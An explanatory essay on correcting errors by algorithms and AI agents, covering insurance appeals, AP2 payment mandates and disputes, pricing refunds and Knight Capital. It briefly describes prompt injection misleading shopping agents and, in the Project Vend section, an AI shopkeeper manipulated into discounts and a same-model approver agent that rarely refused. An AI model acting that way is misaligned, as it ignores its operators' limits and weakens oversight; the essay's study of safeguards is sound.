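Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that results like the radiologists' are typical. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and wrote that the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies expect, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable because they assume people can do this. An agency can buy a doubtful system, assign an employee to check its output and call the system safe. When it fails, the agency and the software's seller can blame the employee.

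Green wants the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, before it adopts the system. The public could then review that justification, and the system would need democratic approval. He doesn't propose removing the people who oversee the algorithm.

Appeals have a good defence, because many of the policies Green criticises have an employee watch a stream of mostly correct outputs, whereas an appeal concerns one disputed decision, often with new evidence. American insurers reversed about 380,000 denials on appeal in a single year. The hotline study is also evidence that staff can spot some errors unprompted. None of this answers the second criticism, because an insurer could cite those reversals as proof that its safeguards work while 3.6 million denials go unexamined.

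The nH Predict case complicates the view that human oversight mainly protects the institution. UnitedHealth's customers had a claim that survived in court because the company had promised that physicians would decide. A promise of human judgement can therefore expose a company to liability if people don't really exercise that judgement, but only if customers can obtain the records to prove it. In this case, obtaining them took a lawsuit and a court order more than two years after the complaint.

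Requiring approval beforehand can also fail, since Australian ministers approved Robodebt. Green's demand for evidence is the more useful half of his proposal, because an agency that has to publish its reviewers' detection rate can't simply assert that a human is involved.

### Who doesn't appeal

The plaintiffs in the nH Predict case allege that the insurer counts on patients being too ill, too poorly informed or too short of money to appeal. These obstacles are plausible whatever the insurer intends. An appeal takes time, and a patient recovering from a stroke may depend on a relative or a doctor's office to write it. Those who most need nursing care may therefore struggle most to appeal. The inspector general reported that insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else.

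Personal circumstances can't fully explain how often denials are appealed. In 2024, patients and doctors appealed 19.9% of denials by CVS Health but only 1.6% of those by Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group. How an insurer is organised and whether doctors appeal for their patients probably matter a good deal.

When one group appeals less often than another, it can end up with worse outcomes even if the original decisions were equally accurate for both. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies cover to 1,000 patients who have a relative to help them and 1,000 who don't. If 30% of the first group and 5% of the second appeal, and every appeal succeeds, 700 patients in the first group and 950 in the second remain without cover. An insurer that studied only its appeals would see 300 cases from the first group and 50 from the second, and might design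 its corrections around the group with fewer uncorrected errors.

Winning an appeal may not settle the matter either. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth requested updated medical records from patients immediately after they won and then restarted the process. If so, some patients stopped appealing only because they were worn out.

### Reopening similar cases

An institution can reach people who never appealed by treating a successful appeal as a possible sign of a wider fault. In the running example, the claims agent misreads an exclusion and wrongly denies 600 claims in a month, of which patients appeal 60. The insurer could proceed as follows:

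1. The reviewer records why the denial was wrong. A missing surgeon's report usually concerns one patient, whereas a misread exclusion could affect many.
2. Software counts reversals by cause. If exclusion 14 normally leads to two reversals a month and now leads to 50, someone investigates.
3. Staff stop the agent from applying that exclusion and search the audit trail for every denial that cites it, going back to before the first known error.
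4. Reviewers decide those cases again. If the search finds 900 denials and each takes 15 minutes, this is 225 hours of work.
5. The insurer pays the patients it wrongly refused and writes to them, without requiring an appeal or enforcing a deadline that has passed.

The search has to be wider than the fault seems to be. If staff look only for knee operations because the first patient had one, they will miss the hip operations that the agent refused under the same exclusion. A wide search also finds correct denials, so somebody has to review the results before the insurer reverses any of them. For small claims, it may be cheaper to pay them all than to review each one.

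If each claim is worth €4,000, correcting only the 60 appealed cases costs the insurer €240,000. Reopening the other 540 would cost a further €2.16 million, so the insurer would probably do it only if a regulator or a contract required it. The insurer can still reimburse a patient who paid for her own operation, but a patient who went without treatment because the insurer refused to authorise it may need a new medical assessment, and perhaps compensation for the harm.

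### Checking decisions that nobody appealed

A search for similar cases starts from a known fault. To find other faults, an institution can have people review a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed, much as the inspector general did with a sample of all denials.

Suppose the insurer with the 10,000 denials picks 300 of the 9,000 unappealed ones at random, and reviewers find that 39 (13%) were wrong. The best estimate is then 1,170 wrong denials among the 9,000, with a 95% confidence interval of about 830 to 1,510. That range is wide, but it rules out both the first and last rows of the earlier table. At $150 a review, the sample costs $45,000, while reviewing all 9,000 would cost $1.35 million.

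The insurer should correct the 39 cases and look for common causes, since each cause may lead to a wider search. It can also divide the denials into groups and sample more heavily where a mistake does the most harm, such as nursing care or cancer treatment. A purely random sample of 300 could easily miss a fault that affects one rare operation.

As in an appeal, the reviewers should reach their own conclusion before they see the system's reasoning. They should also have no stake in the result. An insurer that reviews its own denials has an interest in finding few errors, so it is better to use outside doctors, as the inspector general did, than an internal quality team.

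More detailed reporting would help regulators decide where to sample. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, is testing collecting prior authorisation data by plan and type of service this year and expects to extend this to all plans in 2027, according to KFF. The inspector general wants the agency to collect data on each request, including which contractor handled it. With such records, an auditor could draw a sample from naviHealth's unappealed nursing-facility denials. To count the mistakes that came from nH Predict, the auditor would also need to know what the program had predicted for each patient and whether a physician had departed from that prediction.

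## Refunds and disputes when AI agents make payments

When an AI agent buys the wrong thing, someone else already has the buyer's money, unlike in the earlier example, where the insurer still has the €4,000 it owes the patient and can pay her late. Whether the buyer gets the money back depends on how the agent paid, what they had allowed it to buy and who kept the evidence. Fortune (2026) reported in April that relatively few people use agents to make purchases yet, so payment companies are writing dispute rules before many disputes have arisen.

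### Authorisation, settlement and finality

A payment has three important moments. At authorisation, the buyer's bank checks the account and approves the payment. At settlement, the money moves from the buyer's bank to the seller's. At finality, the sender loses the power to cancel. A card payment usually settles a day or more after the bank approves it, while an instant transfer passes all three within seconds.

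"Authorisation" has a second meaning, which causes much of the trouble in disputes. In law, a payment is authorised if the account holder permitted it. A bank can approve a payment that its customer never permitted, for example when a thief uses her card number.

A final payment can still be refunded, but the refund is a new payment that compensates the buyer without undoing the original one. In a chargeback, the buyer's bank takes the money back from the seller's bank under the card network's rules, and the seller's bank recovers it from the seller. No other common payment method gives buyers as strong a remedy against a seller who refuses to cooperate.

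| Payment | Who can send the money back | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Card | The seller, by cancelling before settlement or refunding later; the buyer's bank, through a chargeback | Usually about 120 days for a chargeback |
| Bank debit, which the seller collects from the buyer's account | The seller; the buyer's bank, by returning the debit | In the US, 60 days for a debit the consumer didn't authorise, but two banking days for most business accounts; in the euro area, eight weeks for any reason and 13 months without authorisation |
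| Instant transfer | The recipient, usually after the sender's bank asks for the money back | None, because the recipient can refuse |
| Stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar | The recipient; some issuers can freeze tokens, normally for the police or a court | None |

An instant transfer can be final between the two banks while the account holder still has a claim against her own bank. If a thief sends $500 from an American consumer's account, her bank may have to refund her even though it can't recover the money from the thief. If the thief instead takes stablecoins from a digital wallet she controls herself, she has no bank to ask for a refund.

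### What an American bank must do after a complaint

In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, including debit card purchases, bank debits and instant transfers. Regulation Z covers credit cards. *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025) explains what has to happen after a customer reports an error.

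| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The customer reports the error, in writing or by telephone | 60 days after the bank sends the statement that first includes it |
| The bank finishes investigating | 10 business days, or 20 if the transfer took place within 30 days of the first deposit into the account |
| The bank finishes a longer investigation, if it has provisionally credited the customer | 45 calendar days, or 90 for debit card purchases, transfers started abroad and new accounts |
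| The bank corrects an error it has found | One business day |
| The bank reports the result | Three business days after it finishes |

Suppose a customer disputes a $180 debit card purchase on Monday, 1 June. The bank has until 15 June to finish investigating, or until 30 August if it gives her a provisional credit that she can spend freely in the meantime. The bank can hold back up to $50 of the credit if it has reason to believe that someone made the payment without permission. It must not delay the investigation until she has filed a police report or tried to resolve the dispute with the shop.

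If the bank decides against her, it can take the credit back. It must explain its findings in writing and tell her that she can ask for the documents it relied on. For five business days, it must also honour her cheques and preauthorised payments without overdraft fees if the credit would have covered them. The patient in the insurance example had no such protection when her rent payment bounced.

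The bank also has the burden of proof when a customer reports an unauthorised transfer. If it can't establish that she authorised the payment, it has to refund her, less any amount she is liable for under the regulation. By contrast, a patient who appeals a denied claim usually has to make the case herself. But the bank has to follow these steps only when the customer complains, not when it discovers an error itself, so someone who never reads her statements gets little from the deadlines.

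The protection is also much weaker against an agent's mistakes than against theft. The law firm Goodwin notes in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* that if a consumer gives an agent her credentials, Regulation E presumes that she authorised the agent's transfers, even those beyond what she intended. She remains responsible unless the bank has received notice that she withdrew permission, or the bank has breached its own security procedures. The bank has the burden of proof, but the fact that she shared her login details is strong evidence in its favour.

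Regulation Z gives credit card users somewhat more scope to dispute payments. A purchase counts as authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. However, a cardholder can also dispute a charge for goods that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. If she wins, the seller normally bears the loss rather than the bank.

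A business has less protection than a consumer. For commercial payment orders and wire transfers, American state law lets a bank and its customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally liable for the payment even if nobody authorised it. So if an American insurer's AI agent wired $4,000 to a stranger, the bank would probably owe the insurer nothing, and the insurer would have to pursue the stranger or the agent's supplier.

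### How AP2 records permission

Most of these disputes depend on what the buyer permitted, but ordinary payment records contain very little about that. A card statement, for example, lists a shop, an amount and a date. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to add signed evidence of the buyer's permission, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, is continuing work on it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of mandate. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and is checked by the seller. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay and to whom, and is checked by the payment companies.

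An open mandate sets limits on a purchase the agent hasn't found yet, while a closed one covers a specific cart and price. If the buyer is present when the purchase is completed, she approves the closed mandates herself. Otherwise, she approves the open ones in advance and the agent signs the closed ones.

The sample in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* concerns a pair of gold trainers in women's size 9:

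1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate for one pair of these trainers from one shop, and an open payment mandate for up to $200 to that shop. Both expire after an hour.
2. A "trusted surface", meaning a screen that runs on ordinary software without AI, displays the mandates. The buyer approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and can leave.
3. The agent fills a cart. The shop signs it, which fixes the item, the price of $199 and a 30-day return policy.
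4. The agent signs the closed mandates with its own key. The open mandates name that key, so another program can't use them.
5. The company that holds the buyer's card details, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token for this purchase.
6. The shop checks the checkout mandate against the cart and the buyer's limits. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to the same cart.
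7. The shop signs a checkout receipt and the processor signs a payment receipt.

In the sample, the agent signs the closed payment mandate 13 seconds after the open one begins. The designers assume that nobody can reliably stop hidden instructions from misleading the agent, so ordinary software has to do every check. An attacker might persuade the agent to choose a bad pair of shoes, but shouldn't be able to make it spend $2,000.

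The limits can also cover the card used, the date, and the total budget for a series of purchases. If a checking program doesn't recognise a kind of limit, it must treat that limit as failed. The seller can then ask the buyer to return and approve the purchase in person. This is a sensible default, though frequent interruptions would make an agent much less useful.

The documentation is inconsistent about units. It defines the price limit in whole cents, but the short example beside the definition has a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. The full sample has 20000, meaning $200, so a program that read this number as dollars would let the agent spend $20,000.

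### Checking the mandates in a dispute

Receipts and mandates contain hashes, the fingerprints described in the discussion of audit trails, and these tie the documents together. In a dispute, AP2 requires five checks:

- The checkout mandate must pass the same checks that the shop should have made at the time of sale.
- Someone must recalculate the fingerprint of the signed cart independently.
- The checkout receipt must match the closed checkout mandate.
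- The payment mandate must be valid for that same cart.
- The payment receipt must match the closed payment mandate.

These checks would expose a shop that changed the price in its records from $199 to $249 after the sale. But any difference in how a company stored the text would also change the fingerprint, so the companies have to keep the signed documents in their original form, not just an order summary in the shop's database.

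To protect privacy, the protocol gives the shop and the payment companies different documents. The buyer's bank may therefore know that she allowed a payment of up to $200 but not which shoes she allowed. To find out, the bank needs the checkout mandate, which the shop or the agent should have. According to the specification, automatic retrieval of this mandate would be very useful, but retrieval is outside its scope, as are record retention and the process for resolving disputes.

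Those omissions matter because people with an interest in the outcome are likely to hold the evidence. The shop has good reason to produce a mandate that supports it, but a buyer who needs the mandate has to hope that the shop or the agent's provider kept it. AP2 doesn't set a minimum time for keeping it, and a dispute over shoes might begin four months after the purchase. AP2 also doesn't decide who pays when the records establish a mistake, which still depends on the network's rules, the parties' contracts and the law.

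### Short expiry instead of revocation

AP2's authorization framework has steps for the buyer to give permission and for the agent to prove it has permission, but none for the buyer to withdraw it. The shop and payment companies don't have to check whether the buyer has withdrawn permission. The documentation recommends that open mandates last only as long as the task requires, and that the maker of the shopping agent let users manage active mandates.

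Suppose the buyer cancels the order for the trainers in her agent's app 20 minutes after approving it. An agent that is working properly will stop, but one that a malicious page has misled may still present the mandate, which will pass every required check for another 40 minutes. The buyer could ask her bank to block the card, but that would also stop her other payments on it. Payment companies may invalidate tokens they have issued, but the framework has no standard way for her to request this.

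Risking a $200 loss for an hour seems tolerable, but short expiry is a much weaker substitute for revocation when the purchase repeats. The documentation describes mandates as long-lived, and one example permits 12 monthly purchases. If each costs $80 and the buyer changes her mind after three, the agent could still spend $720 over the next nine months. Either mandates have to expire sooner, with the buyer renewing them each time, or somebody has to build the missing revocation check.

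Withdrawing permission in the app may not be legally enough. According to Goodwin, the bank's responsibility changes only when the bank receives notice. A buyer who cancels a recurring purchase should tell both the agent's provider and her bank, and a good provider would notify the bank for her.

### The wrong boots, within the limit

In a hypothetical case, a buyer asks her agent for waterproof boots in size 39 for under $200. The agent drafts an open mandate that lists three boots from one shop as acceptable. One of them, the Ridge, is suede and leaks. The approval screen shows only the three names and the price limit, and she approves the mandate with her fingerprint. An hour later, only the Ridge is in stock. The agent buys it for $180, and the shop delivers it as ordered.

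The customer can't credibly claim that she never authorised the purchase, because she signed a mandate that names the boot and sets a limit above its price. In a debit card dispute, her bank has the burden of proof, but this evidence should meet it. She can't claim an incorrect transfer either, because the right shop received the right amount.

With a credit card, she could argue that the shop hadn't delivered the goods as agreed. This argument also fails because of the signed cart, unless the shop had described the Ridge as waterproof. Before mandates, the shop might have had only a delivery address and an IP address as evidence. The mandate is much better evidence, which is fair when a buyer is lying about a purchase she regrets. But this buyer is telling the truth, and the mandate weakens her case because it proves what she approved, not what she asked for.

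Her best remedy is probably an ordinary return. If the shop accepts returns within 30 days, she gets her $180 back but may have to pay the postage. This won't work if the agent bought a final-sale item or a concert ticket for the wrong night.

She could also claim against the company that provides the agent, since its software listed a leaking boot as waterproof. No statute settles such disputes, so Goodwin expects them to be decided case by case under general legal principles, according to what the user asked for, what the agent understood and what records exist. The most useful record is her original request, but it isn't in either mandate and the provider may have the only copy. If the provider deletes conversations after 30 days and she complains on day 40, the remaining evidence favours the provider.

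Some mistakes are harder still to judge. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within every limit the traveller set but leaves her one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. She never specified a longer connection, yet any sensible person would have understood that she wanted to catch the second plane. No agent can ask about every such assumption before it buys.

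A more specific mandate would have helped with the boots. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limit, and "waterproof" could be one if shops published that property in a form that software can check. But the agent drafts the mandate, and its maker has some reason to keep the limits loose because fewer purchases then fail. Showing the buyer's own words beside the agent's list on the trusted screen would help more. She might have noticed the mismatch if she had seen "waterproof" next to "Ridge, suede".

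### A purchase over the limit

Suppose the boots cost $230. The wallet company checks the price against the $200 limit, refuses to release a payment token and returns a signed receipt with an error. The agent can't complete the purchase, so the buyer has nothing to dispute. Mandates work best for limits like this, because a program can easily check a price.

If the wallet company skips the check and the payment goes through, the mandate that hurt her in the first case helps her, because it establishes that the agent exceeded its permission and that a company failed to stop it. But it doesn't guarantee a refund from her bank. If the bank treats her as having given the agent her credentials, Regulation E's presumption applies even to payments outside the agent's instructions.

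She could reasonably reply that AP2 is designed to keep card details away from the agent, and that the payment companies received a signed limit before any money moved. That is very different from handing someone a card and asking them not to spend too much. A court might accept the distinction, but counting on it would be unwise. She might have a simpler claim against the wallet company if her contract with it includes a promise to enforce the limit. The technical specification requires the check but doesn't give her a right to sue.

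| What went wrong | What the signed records establish | The buyer's most promising route |
|---|---|---|
| The agent bought a boot on the list that she didn't want | She permitted the purchase | Return the boots |
| The agent spent $230 against a limit of $200 | The agent exceeded its permission, and a check failed | Dispute the payment and claim against the company that missed it |
| The shop sent different boots | She agreed to other goods | Ask the shop for a refund, then dispute the card payment |
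| A thief used her card without a mandate | Nothing that links her to the purchase | Report an unauthorised payment |

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has samples for both card and stablecoin payments. The records are the same for both, but the buyer's remedies differ. If a shop sent the wrong boots after a stablecoin payment, the buyer could prove it as well as she could after a card payment, but only the shop could refund the money.

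### What the card networks ask of agents

Visa and Mastercard have both issued rules or guidance on purchases by agents. According to Goodwin, Visa requires a company that lets people order through AI agents to register with the network, verify the user's identity and instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep transaction records. These duties fill part of the gap that AP2 leaves, since they apply to a particular company and include record-keeping.

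A company that follows the payment network's rules will probably avoid its fines, but a customer can still sue the company for breaking a contract or exceeding her instructions. Registering an agent also doesn't make it better at choosing what to buy.

American Express has gone further and promised to cover some of the agents' mistakes. It announced Amex Agent Purchase Protection on 14 April 2026 as a future benefit. The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* apply to its US credit cards and require the following:

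- The agent must be registered with American Express and use its developer kit.
- The agent must send American Express the purchase intent that the cardholder approved.
- The purchase must depart from that intent.
- The cardholder must first start a return with the seller, where possible.

If the claim succeeds, American Express covers the full price and reasonable charges that resulted directly from the error, which might include return postage. At the time of the announcement, the service for registering agents was still in development, so no cardholder could have met the first condition. American Express reserves the right to change the terms.

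Whether the protection would cover the leaking boots depends on what counts as the approved intent. The purchase clearly departed from the intent if the agent sent "waterproof boots, size 39, under $200", but matched it if the agent sent only the list of three boots. The company may also reject claims when the intent is subjective, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples, so somebody who asked for comfortable boots might not be covered.

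That exclusion is understandable, because a company that refunded every disappointing purchase would attract claims from people who had changed their minds. But the promise is most useful to buyers who already know almost exactly what they want, and people tend to use agents for vague requests they don't want to research themselves.

### False claims and the $34 billion figure

Sellers object that disputes are already too easy. They can cite *Chargebacks* (2026), a Mastercard-sponsored study by Escalent's research firm Javelin. It puts the value of card transactions that buyers disputed and banks charged back in 2025 at $34 billion. That figure doesn't come from the study's survey of 100 American card issuers and 200 American online and subscription sellers.

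Javelin's footnote cites Mastercard's *What’s the true cost of a chargeback in 2025?*, which relies on research by the consultancy Datos Insights. The number apparently originates in Mastercard's *2025 state of chargebacks* (2025), published in March, in which Datos forecast $33.79 billion in chargebacks worldwide for 2025. It is therefore a global forecast, not a count of American losses. A later version, Mastercard's *What’s the true cost of a chargeback for businesses?* (2025), includes a forecast of $46.1 billion for 2029.

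Dishonest buyers account for only part of this amount. In the Datos survey, sellers classed about 45% of their chargebacks as fraudulent, but more than half of those involved a third party, such as a card thief. In those cases the buyer is a victim and the chargeback works as intended. Only about 21% of all chargebacks were first-party fraud, where cardholders dispute their own purchases, and some of those cardholders were unhappy with the goods. Banks put the first-party share at 13%.

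TechRadar's *Businesses globally are set to lose $15 billion in 2025* relays an estimate of the cost of fraudulent chargebacks and blames banking apps for making it easy to lie. The estimate is almost exactly 45% of $33.79 billion, so it probably includes fraud by card thieves. If first-party fraud accounts for 21% of the value of chargebacks as well as 21% of their number, it comes to about $7 billion, which is still enough to give sellers a real complaint.

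Each chargeback is also expensive for sellers. Those in Javelin's survey, all with revenue of at least $100 million, reported spending an average of $128 on each one: $46 in outside fees and $82 internally. The average American chargeback in the Datos survey was $110, so a seller can spend more on handling a dispute than the goods were worth. Banking partners may also penalise a seller that has too many chargebacks, or stop processing its payments.

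Banks and sellers disagree about how often sellers win. According to US figures published by Mastercard, 74 of every 100 disputes become chargebacks, and sellers contest 40 of those. Banks win 30 of the contested chargebacks, sellers win eight, and two go to a further stage. By these figures, sellers win about 20% of the chargebacks they contest, but American sellers reported winning 54%. Escalent found that consumers win almost 90% of disputes, which fits the banks' account better.

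As with the overturned insurance denials, a high success rate in disputes doesn't show that most buyers were right. A bank has a reason to please cardholders, who might otherwise use another card, and a seller may give up because contesting the dispute would cost too much.

Making disputes easier to file has mixed effects. When American banks let people file disputes online, they received 30% to 40% more of them. Some of the extra disputes were probably false, but others will have come from people with a good case who had never bothered to telephone. Three-quarters of cardholders go to their bank without first contacting the seller. When they do contact the seller first, the seller settles the matter about 75% of the time by answering a question or offering a refund or replacement.

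Signed mandates could shift disputes considerably in sellers' favor. If a seller has to spend $82 of staff time to contest a $110 chargeback, contesting is worthwhile only when the chance of winning is above about 75%. If software can collect and check the mandate for $5, that threshold falls to about 5%. Sellers would then contest nearly every chargeback. They would win against many buyers who falsely deny a purchase, but also against many whose agents drafted a bad mandate.

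### Who should pay for an agent's mistake

The agent's provider is in the best position to reduce purchasing mistakes, because it can change the software. The shop sold what the customer's agent ordered, and the bank made the payment that the records allowed. But a disappointed buyer currently has an incentive to describe the agent's mistake as a fault in delivery, since that is the complaint the card rules recognise. If the complaint succeeds, the shop pays for an error it didn't make. Goodwin expects large sellers to shift this risk to the agent's provider by contract, while small ones will often lack the bargaining power.

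A provider could avoid this by refunding obvious errors itself. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 purchases at $110 each and gets ten of them wrong. Refunding all ten costs $1,100, or $1.10 per purchase, and less if the sellers take the goods back. If the buyers use chargebacks instead, the sellers lose the sales and also spend up to $1,280 on handling the disputes. At those figures, the provider could also refund 11 false claims before refunds became more expensive overall than chargebacks.

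The saving would be smaller in practice, because some of the $128 pays for staff and software that a seller needs anyway. False claims would also increase once people learned that nobody checked them. The provider would therefore have to compare each claim with the buyer's original request, which gives it a reason to keep that request for at least as long as the buyer can complain.

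## Correcting prices set by algorithms

A seller's pricing mistake can affect thousands of buyers in a morning, whereas an agent that buys the wrong boots leaves one buyer needing a refund. But the seller is well placed to correct its mistake, because it set the price, took the money and knows who ordered. How much it can undo depends on how far others have already acted on the price.

### From the data to the sale

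Suppose an online shop sells kitchen appliances and a model sets its prices every morning.

| Stage | What happens | How the shop can correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The shop loads its costs, its stock levels and rivals' prices | Replace the bad file |
| Model output | The model proposes $54 for a kettle | Discard the proposal and run the model again |
| Limits | Software checks the proposal against a minimum, a maximum and the largest permitted daily change | Reject it and keep yesterday's price |
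| Approval | An employee or a rule releases the price | Withdraw the approval |
| Publication | The website, the app and price-comparison sites display $54 | Put the old price back everywhere |
| Sale | A customer orders and pays | Refund her, cancel the order or agree new terms |

A shop can fully reverse a price change before publishing it, because nobody outside the shop has seen the new price. After publication, the shop can still restore the old price, but some customers may already have gone elsewhere. A rival's pricing software may also have copied the $54 price, and the shop's own model could then raise its price again the next morning in response.

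The shop shouldn't restore the whole price list, because that could erase later changes by staff. If staff started a toaster sale at noon, loading the 8 a.m. list would end it. It is safer to undo only the price changes that the faulty run made and that nobody has altered since.

Changing the price list doesn't change what a customer has already paid. If she paid too much, the shop can refund the difference. If she paid too little, it can try to cancel the order or, with her agreement, charge her more.

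### Repaying 5,000 orders

At 9 a.m. on Monday, the shop loads a file in which rivals' prices include delivery. The model overestimates the rivals' prices as a result and raises most of the shop's prices by about 10%. The shop blocks only daily changes above 15%, so every new price takes effect. An employee notices the mistake at 3 p.m. and restores the old prices. By then, the shop has taken 5,000 orders at the wrong prices and overcharged customers by an average of $6 per order, or $30,000 in total.

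To calculate the refunds, the shop has to know what it should have charged. Sunday's price may be the wrong comparison, because a supplier could have raised the cost of kettles on Monday. It is better to run the same version of the model again with the corrected file. If a customer bought q items at price p, the corrected price is c and the sales tax rate is t, she is owed

refund = q(p − c)(1 + t)

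For two kettles at $54 each, a corrected price of $48 and 8% tax, this comes to 2 × $6 × 1.08 = $12.96. The shop needs these records to find and repay everyone:

- the items, quantities, discounts, tax and price paid in each order;
- a price version for each item, which links the price to the model, the data file and the limits behind it;
- the times at which each website, app and outside seller started and stopped using that version;
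- the corrected price and the calculation that produced it;
- the payment reference and any earlier refund;
- the buyer's contact details, and whether the new refund arrived.

Small shops are probably the most likely to lack a record of which price version each order used, and the order time is a poor substitute. Suppose a faulty price was live from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. and the app stores prices for 20 minutes. Some customers who ordered at 9:10 paid the old price, and some who ordered at 3:15 paid the faulty one. A search for orders placed between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. would include the first group and miss the second.

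The 5,000 orders also need different corrections:

| Orders | State of the payment | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | The bank has approved it, but the shop hasn't collected it | Collect the lower amount |
| 3,900 | The shop has the money | Refund the difference |
| 250 | The buyer has returned the goods for a full refund | Nothing, except perhaps the return postage |
| 150 | The buyer's card no longer accepts refunds | Ask the buyer for another way to pay |

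Since 250 buyers already have their money back, the shop pays $28,500 to refund the other 4,750. If it instead invites them to apply for a refund and one in ten does, it pays $2,850 and keeps $25,650 that belongs to buyers. It already has the records to repay nearly all of them without an application.

People who saw the higher price and left do not appear in the order records. The shop may know that 2,000 visitors left without buying a kettle, but not how many would have bought it at $48.

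### An AI agent as shopkeeper

Price limits and approval steps are meant to catch a bad price before customers see it. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an AI agent that set prices with very few such controls. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, dealt with employees over Slack and changed the prices at the checkout.

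An AI agent quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking their cost, and sold them at a loss. Employees talked it into giving out discount codes, and it let other customers use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. After one employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, the agent announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but it offered them again within days. A correction made only in a conversation with the model may not last.

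For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, showed the agent each item's cost, and told it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on that phase, counts these required checks among the most effective changes, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Because Anthropic changed several things at once, the results don't isolate the effect of any one control.

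A second agent, the "CEO", had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the CEO approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so customers still got some of the same money. The two agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses, which makes the second a poor check on the first.

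The CEO also told the shopkeeper never to price anything below a 50% margin. Ordinary checkout software could enforce this more reliably by refusing any price below $20 for an item that cost $10. Such a rule would need a separate way to approve genuine clearance sales.

*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the experiment had led to AI-run stores and cafés by June 2026. Newer models are probably much harder to persuade to give a discount, but errors in a cost file can still lead a good model to set wrong prices, so the limits remain useful.

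### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Financial markets have the most developed rules for mistakes in automated pricing and trading. The best-known case concerns Knight Capital, an American broker whose order router sent millions of unwanted orders on 1 August 2012. The router followed fixed rules and didn't use AI. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in its 2013 settlement with Knight, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

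The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg afterward. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting, or flag, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work.

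When the market opened, the flag started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders after it had filled the original orders. The router made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion it hadn't meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million.

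Knight's staff made things worse by trying a rollback. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, so the flag started Power Peg on those servers too. They had restored the old program without restoring the old use of the flag. The appliance shop could make the same mistake if its new model reads a discount of 0.2 as 20% and its old model reads it as 0.2%. Restoring only the old model would then shrink every discount to a hundredth of its intended size. The shop should stop publishing prices first, then restore the model and its settings together.

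Knight had several chances to stop sooner. From 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and an error involving Power Peg. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to anything that could block orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit in about a second.

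The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required better controls from brokers. Their systems must be reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, have a wrong price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. Knight limited how far an order's price could depart from the market price, but this couldn't stop a program from making too many trades at ordinary prices.

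Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, after one of its trading desks used test data to generate real price quotes. It fixed that system but did not broadly consider whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

The EU requires a kill switch more explicitly. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, an investment firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders at every trading venue. A kill switch would have limited Knight's losses but not reversed the trades already made.

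### Why exchanges rarely cancel trades

Knight would have gained a great deal if the exchanges had cancelled all its trades, but the other party to each trade may have already acted on it. Suppose a dealer sells Knight 10,000 shares at $22, then buys 10,000 from someone else at $21.90 to replace them, expecting a profit of $1,000. If the exchange cancels her sale after the price has fallen back to $20, she still has the shares she bought at $21.90 and is down $19,000, although she made no mistake. If the exchange cancels her purchase as well, the problem passes to the person who sold to her.

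Knight's unwanted trades also affected other traders. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading volume while the price moved by more than 10%. The SEC found that some traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones. Cancelling the trades would take money from those who got better prices without repaying everyone who got worse ones.

American exchanges cancel only "clearly erroneous" trades, usually when a party complains within 30 minutes. At the time of the Knight failure, if an error affected more than 20 stocks, a trade generally qualified only if its price was at least 30% away from a reference price. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Knight bore the cost of the rest.

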